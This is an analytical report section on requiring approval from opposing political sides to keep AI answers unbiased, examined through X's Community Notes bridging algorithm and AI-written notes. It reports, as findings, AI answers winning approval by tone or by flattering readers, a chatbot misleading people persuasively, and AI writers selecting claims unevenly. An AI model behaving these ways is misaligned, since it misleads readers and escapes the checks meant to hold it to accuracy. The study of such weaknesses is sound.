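Stray and colleagues also chose questions about values and didn't score the answers for accuracy. Their results therefore apply more directly to a chatbot discussing police hiring than to a fact-checker checking whether crime rose by 30%. On factual questions, seeking equal approval can conflict with accuracy, as the earlier example of the 14 murders showed. Hall gives a similar warning about perceived slant. Harrison reports that he and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear factual answers, where readers might see even a plain statement of fact as biased.

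The participants' comments give some idea of what they were rewarding. An AI model sorted the comments on answers that people had rated highly.

| Reason for liking the answer | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Agreement with the reader | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 24% | 26% | 13% |
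| Supporting evidence | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Readers clearly favoured one-sided answers more when they agreed with them. Requiring approval from both sides makes it harder for a model to score well by flattering one side, though it could still flatter both. Readers who liked the balanced answers seldom mentioned accuracy or evidence, so those answers seem to have succeeded mainly through tone and structure. They may still have been accurate, but approval is weak evidence about whether readers had noticed any errors.

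Some readers objected to balance itself. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Complaints about false balance appeared in 10% of the comments on disliked balanced answers and 6% of those on disliked default answers. But readers disliked only 4% of the balanced answers.

### Whether opponents would keep an answer accurate

Stray and colleagues hypothesise that their definition will push models towards accuracy. If an answer misleads readers in favour of one side, people on the other side should object and approve of it less. That would widen the gap between the two sides' scores, so an answer without the misleading claim would do better.

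The hypothesis depends on whether opponents notice the error. Suppose an accurate answer about crime in Port Ellery scores 0.65 with both Mayor Hale's supporters and her opponents. A second version says the survey of victims found a fall in violence, when it found no clear change. The false claim raises the score among Hale's supporters to 0.72. If her opponents notice it and their score drops to 0.48, the definition selects the accurate answer. But if they don't notice and their score stays at 0.65, the false version scores higher with her supporters and no lower with her opponents. The accurate answer is no longer on the frontier, and the definition selects the false one.

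Research on crowds offers some support for the hypothesis. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* argues that political motives operate separately from the wish to be accurate, so people with stronger political motives may often judge claims more accurately. In two experiments reported in *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians*, participants judged 20 political statements, saw other people's judgements and could then revise their own. Their accuracy improved relative to a control group only when the other people were politically mixed.

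Crowds have limits, though. Researchers writing for Tech Policy Press found that no method of combining laypeople's judgements of news articles matched a single professional fact-checker, although the best two came close (68% against 69.4%). These studies also asked people whether something was true, not whether they approved of an answer. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the arguments of a chatbot that was misleading them as stronger than those of one that was correcting them. Those participants were undecided, so committed opponents might have been harder to fool.

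Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by choosing well-documented factual disputes and writing three answers to each: one that is accurate, one that contains a false claim favouring one side, and one that misleads using only true statements. People on both sides would score the answers without access to a fact-check, and the researchers would count how often the accurate one achieved maximum equal approval. The test should include myths that both sides believe, because neither side would have a reason to object to them.

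A cheaper first step would be to use the PARETO data. Professional fact-checkers could score the factual claims in the 1,600 published answers, and researchers could then check whether errors that favour one side reduce approval on the other. They would have to combine many answers to see a pattern, because only about nine people from each side rated each answer.

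## Requiring approval from people who disagree

X already requires approval from people who disagree before it shows a Community Note, a short correction that volunteers write and rate. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. This safeguard has more evidence from real use than any other, so Community Notes is the best available test of the fifth premise, that existing safeguards do not remove a tilt.

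### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

At first, the programme showed a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, so a large group with the same politics could approve its own notes. In February 2022, X (then Twitter) replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which gives higher scores to content approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

The algorithm counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts each rating as a sum:

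predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general average reflects how favourably people rate notes overall, and generosity is how much more or less favourably than average one rater tends to rate them. Viewpoint scores can be positive or negative. If a rater's score and a note's score have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, the product is negative and lowers it. The note's helpfulness is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint cannot explain.

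The algorithm finds the scores that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, without using any labels for raters' politics. People who often agree end up with similar viewpoint scores. In practice, negative scores correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive scores to right-leaning ones, though the scores may also reflect other kinds of disagreement.

According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, X currently shows a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note can appear or disappear until two weeks after it was written.

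Suppose Mayor Hale posts that Port Ellery has never been safer, and two people propose notes. Note A accuses her of hiding a crime wave. Note B gives the police figures and explains the new counting rule. The same 100 people rate both notes. Of these, 90 support the challenger and have a viewpoint of +1, and 10 support Hale and have a viewpoint of −1. The general average is 0.20, and all the raters are equally generous.

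| | Challenger's supporters who rate it helpful | Hale's supporters who rate it helpful | All raters | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

For Note A, the prediction has to equal 1 for the challenger's supporters (0.20 + helpfulness + viewpoint) and 0 for Hale's (0.20 + helpfulness − viewpoint), so helpfulness must be 0.30 and viewpoint 0.50. For Note B, both groups average 0.70, so viewpoint is 0 and helpfulness is 0.50. The old rule would have shown Note A but not Note B.

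The example leaves out an adjustment that pulls scores towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings. By Laprevotte's formula, a note whose ratings would eventually justify a helpfulness of 0.50 scores only 0.26 after ten ratings and needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This prevents a few enthusiasts from getting a note shown. The adjustment is five times stronger for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so the algorithm favours viewpoint as the explanation when either could account for a note's support. An extra "helpful" rating from someone on the note's own side can even lower its score.

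### What changed when X dropped majority rule

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Under the new algorithm, the viewpoint scores of contributors and notes fell less clearly into two camps. Negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of the total but followed the division between the camps less closely. The algorithm also reached a decision on fewer notes than majority rule had.

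Ten independent evaluators judged a sample of 160 notes. The notes from after the switch scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The programme was also growing at the time, so the new algorithm may not have caused all the changes. Bertani and colleagues found similar results among people who contributed in both periods, which makes new members a less likely explanation.

Notes that win approval can be very accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But there are many authoritative sources on vaccines, so notes on a dispute like the one over Port Ellery's crime figures might be less accurate.

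### How raters judge notes written by AI

Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. X gives it lists of posts that users have questioned and requires 50 trial notes before its notes can go to raters. The notes carry an AI label and go through the same scoring as human ones. If an operator deletes the instruction to be accurate from the system prompt, raters still score the notes.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system wrote no note for 36% of the posts it received. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts.

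X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But this comparison was unfair to the AI, which could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote two-thirds of theirs before the AI wrote its own. The AI notes had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

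Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings instead of final outcomes, accounting for each rater's viewpoint, and found that people near the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. Second, they recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged the competing notes. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Neither method is perfect, because reading one note may have changed how people judged the next.

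The AI's advantage was just under 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters but about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Right-leaning raters may trust AI less or dislike the sources it often cited, such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, or the notes may have leaned left. The study can't separate these explanations. If the notes leaned left, the approval rule should have hidden the worst of them.

Raters seem to have liked the AI notes more for their sources and tone than for their accuracy. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and less often called the AI notes argumentative or biased. But when they criticised a note, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often.

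Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, seems to contradict the raw result. Among 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of those written by AI and 8.9% of those written by people. On political subjects the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. (The report's monthly counts of human notes add up to more than its total, so the overall human rate may be nearer 8%.)

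Purnell included human notes on any post, whereas AI writers work from lists of posts where users want a note and one is more likely to be shown. On the posts that Li and Bakker studied, 18.0% of human notes were shown, about twice the human average in Purnell's data. Much of the AI's apparent advantage could therefore come from which posts it writes about.

AI writers are weaker at judging whether a post needs correcting. In Purnell's data, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of the rejected notes were fact-checks of jokes.

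Raters also stop some plain errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term. Raters kept these notes hidden from the public, along with another AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of the Boston note spread until Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

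### A few operators write many of the visible notes

AI's share of visible notes has grown so fast that counts from different months of 2026 seem to conflict.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of visible notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts (CJR) | 5% to 10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI accounts (Purnell) | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI contributors (Indicator) | 50.3% |
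| 2 to 29 June 2026 | X's own AI writer (Miller and colleagues) | 52% |

Purnell's figure is an average that includes the first months, when AI wrote very little. Indicator had predicted that AI-written notes would make up half of all visible notes by December.

In May, Indicator called the eight contributors "anonymous bots" and said that power over the programme was passing to a few hobbyists and researchers. In September, Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, said the largest AI writer was theirs. That writer uses several accounts, so some of Indicator's eight probably belonged to the company.

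If 1,000 volunteers each have a slant, many of the slants will cancel out, but one operator's slant can affect every note it writes. Purnell warns that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent bias despite the bridging algorithm. In this programme, the largest operator also sets the rules, and its chatbot's instructions on political subjects have changed before.

Outsiders can check this writer more easily than they could check Grok in 2025. The company has published its code and prompts, which is more than the federal disclosure rules require. X also publishes its scoring code, the notes and the ratings, so researchers could notice if it lowered the threshold for one kind of note. The writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and needs approval from the same raters.

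### Raters don't choose what to check

People approve each note separately, so requiring their approval can't prevent an AI writer from choosing unevenly which false posts to correct. If an AI writer in Port Ellery corrected only the challenger's false posts, people on both sides might still approve every note.

Other writers partly fill the gap. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by AI. But 42% had no note proposed by a person, so readers of those posts depended entirely on what AI operators had chosen to check.

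The company's writer makes this choice in stages, starting from lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from questions to Grok such as "is this true?". These two signals may direct the writer towards different parties' posts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) cites research showing that people who request notes disproportionately target posts by Democrats, whereas Renault and colleagues found that people who question Grok ask more often about posts by Republicans. It is unclear which signal has more influence on the lists.

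A model then predicts which posts will end up with a visible note, and the writer skips those unlikely to get one. In June, 17% of the 682,889 posts in the largest list passed this filter. The prediction depends partly on how many notes the post's author has received before and how raters judged those notes. A politician whom volunteers have often corrected might therefore receive more AI notes.

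X's limits on how many notes AI writers may submit also affect which claims they check. A writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes shown minus the number rejected, divided by all its notes with enough ratings to count. Suppose one writer specialises in health hoaxes, and out of 100 rated notes, X shows 24 and raters reject 4. Its hit rate is 20%, and it may submit 500 notes a day. Another writer checks election claims and has 13 of its 100 rated notes shown and 3 rejected. Its hit rate is 10%, so it may submit only 50 a day. The limit discourages useless notes but also gives operators a reason to avoid claims that divide the parties.

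### True corrections that one side rejects

Suppose someone writes an accurate note correcting the claim by Hale's party that Port Ellery had no murders last year. If nearly all of Hale's supporters rate it unhelpful, the note will fail just as Note A did. The algorithm uses only ratings, so it can't distinguish a partisan note from an accurate one that partisans dislike.

*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, cites a report on election misinformation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In that report, 74% of the accurate notes did not get enough agreement for X to show them.

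Some of these notes may have lacked raters rather than support. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed the algorithm's other main checks but scored below 0.40 for helpfulness. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind several notes X has already shown. In tests on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as good as the notes that only X's algorithm had selected. But the rule would do little for the note about the murders, because it also takes account of opposition from each side.

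Withholding accurate notes that lack approval from both sides can favour one party. Suppose parties A and B each publish 100 false posts, and each post has an accurate note. If A's supporters accept 40 of the notes on their party's posts and B's accept only 20, then 60 of A's false posts and 80 of B's will remain uncorrected. B benefits because its supporters accept fewer notes, even though every note that readers see is accurate and has support from both sides. The maximum equal approval definition has the same weakness.

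Notes can also lose approval after they appear. Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes that X showed between late 2022 and mid-2024, before AI writers joined, and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Once a note was visible, it got more support from people with views similar to its writer's and more negative ratings from people with opposing views. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by left-leaning authors. Left-leaning authors could therefore have escaped correction more often, but the notes on their posts may also have been worse.

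### Raters who work together

Raters can also act in bad faith. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings. In datasets built to resemble X's, it hid more than 40% of the helpful notes even when every rater was honest. If 5% to 20% of raters were dishonest, they could keep notes they targeted from appearing. These results depend on assumptions about how people rate and don't show how often such attacks happen.

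CJR reports more than 20 cases in which channels on the messaging service Telegram urged their subscribers to rate notes as unhelpful. In one case, the note lost its "helpful" status within about a day, though other raters might have turned against it anyway. Getting a slanted note shown should be harder than blocking a good one, because a note needs support from both sides to be shown. However, Laprevotte cites research suggesting that some accounts could fake this agreement.

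### Which steps the approval rule protects

The rule protects some steps between a post and its correction much better than others.

| Step | Protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | None | Correcting mostly one side |
| Finding sources | Partial | Relevant sources that the writer left out |
| Reaching a verdict | Good, if one side notices the error | Myths that both sides believe |
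| Wording the note | Good | Omissions that raters miss |
| Showing the note | Neither side can approve a note alone | Either side can block a true one |

The fifth premise is therefore too strong as a claim about wording. An operator who wrote "Hale is hiding a crime wave" would have trouble getting the note shown, however many notes they submitted. The premise holds for the choice of claims, which raters don't control, and for accurate corrections that one party's supporters refuse to accept.

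The rule is also hard to apply outside Community Notes. According to figures that Bertani and colleagues cite, notes that become visible take an average of 26 hours to appear after the post, partly because enough people have to rate them first. A chatbot answers one person within seconds, often in private. If a Port Ellery resident asks the city's chatbot about crime, nobody from the other political side will see the answer before the resident does.
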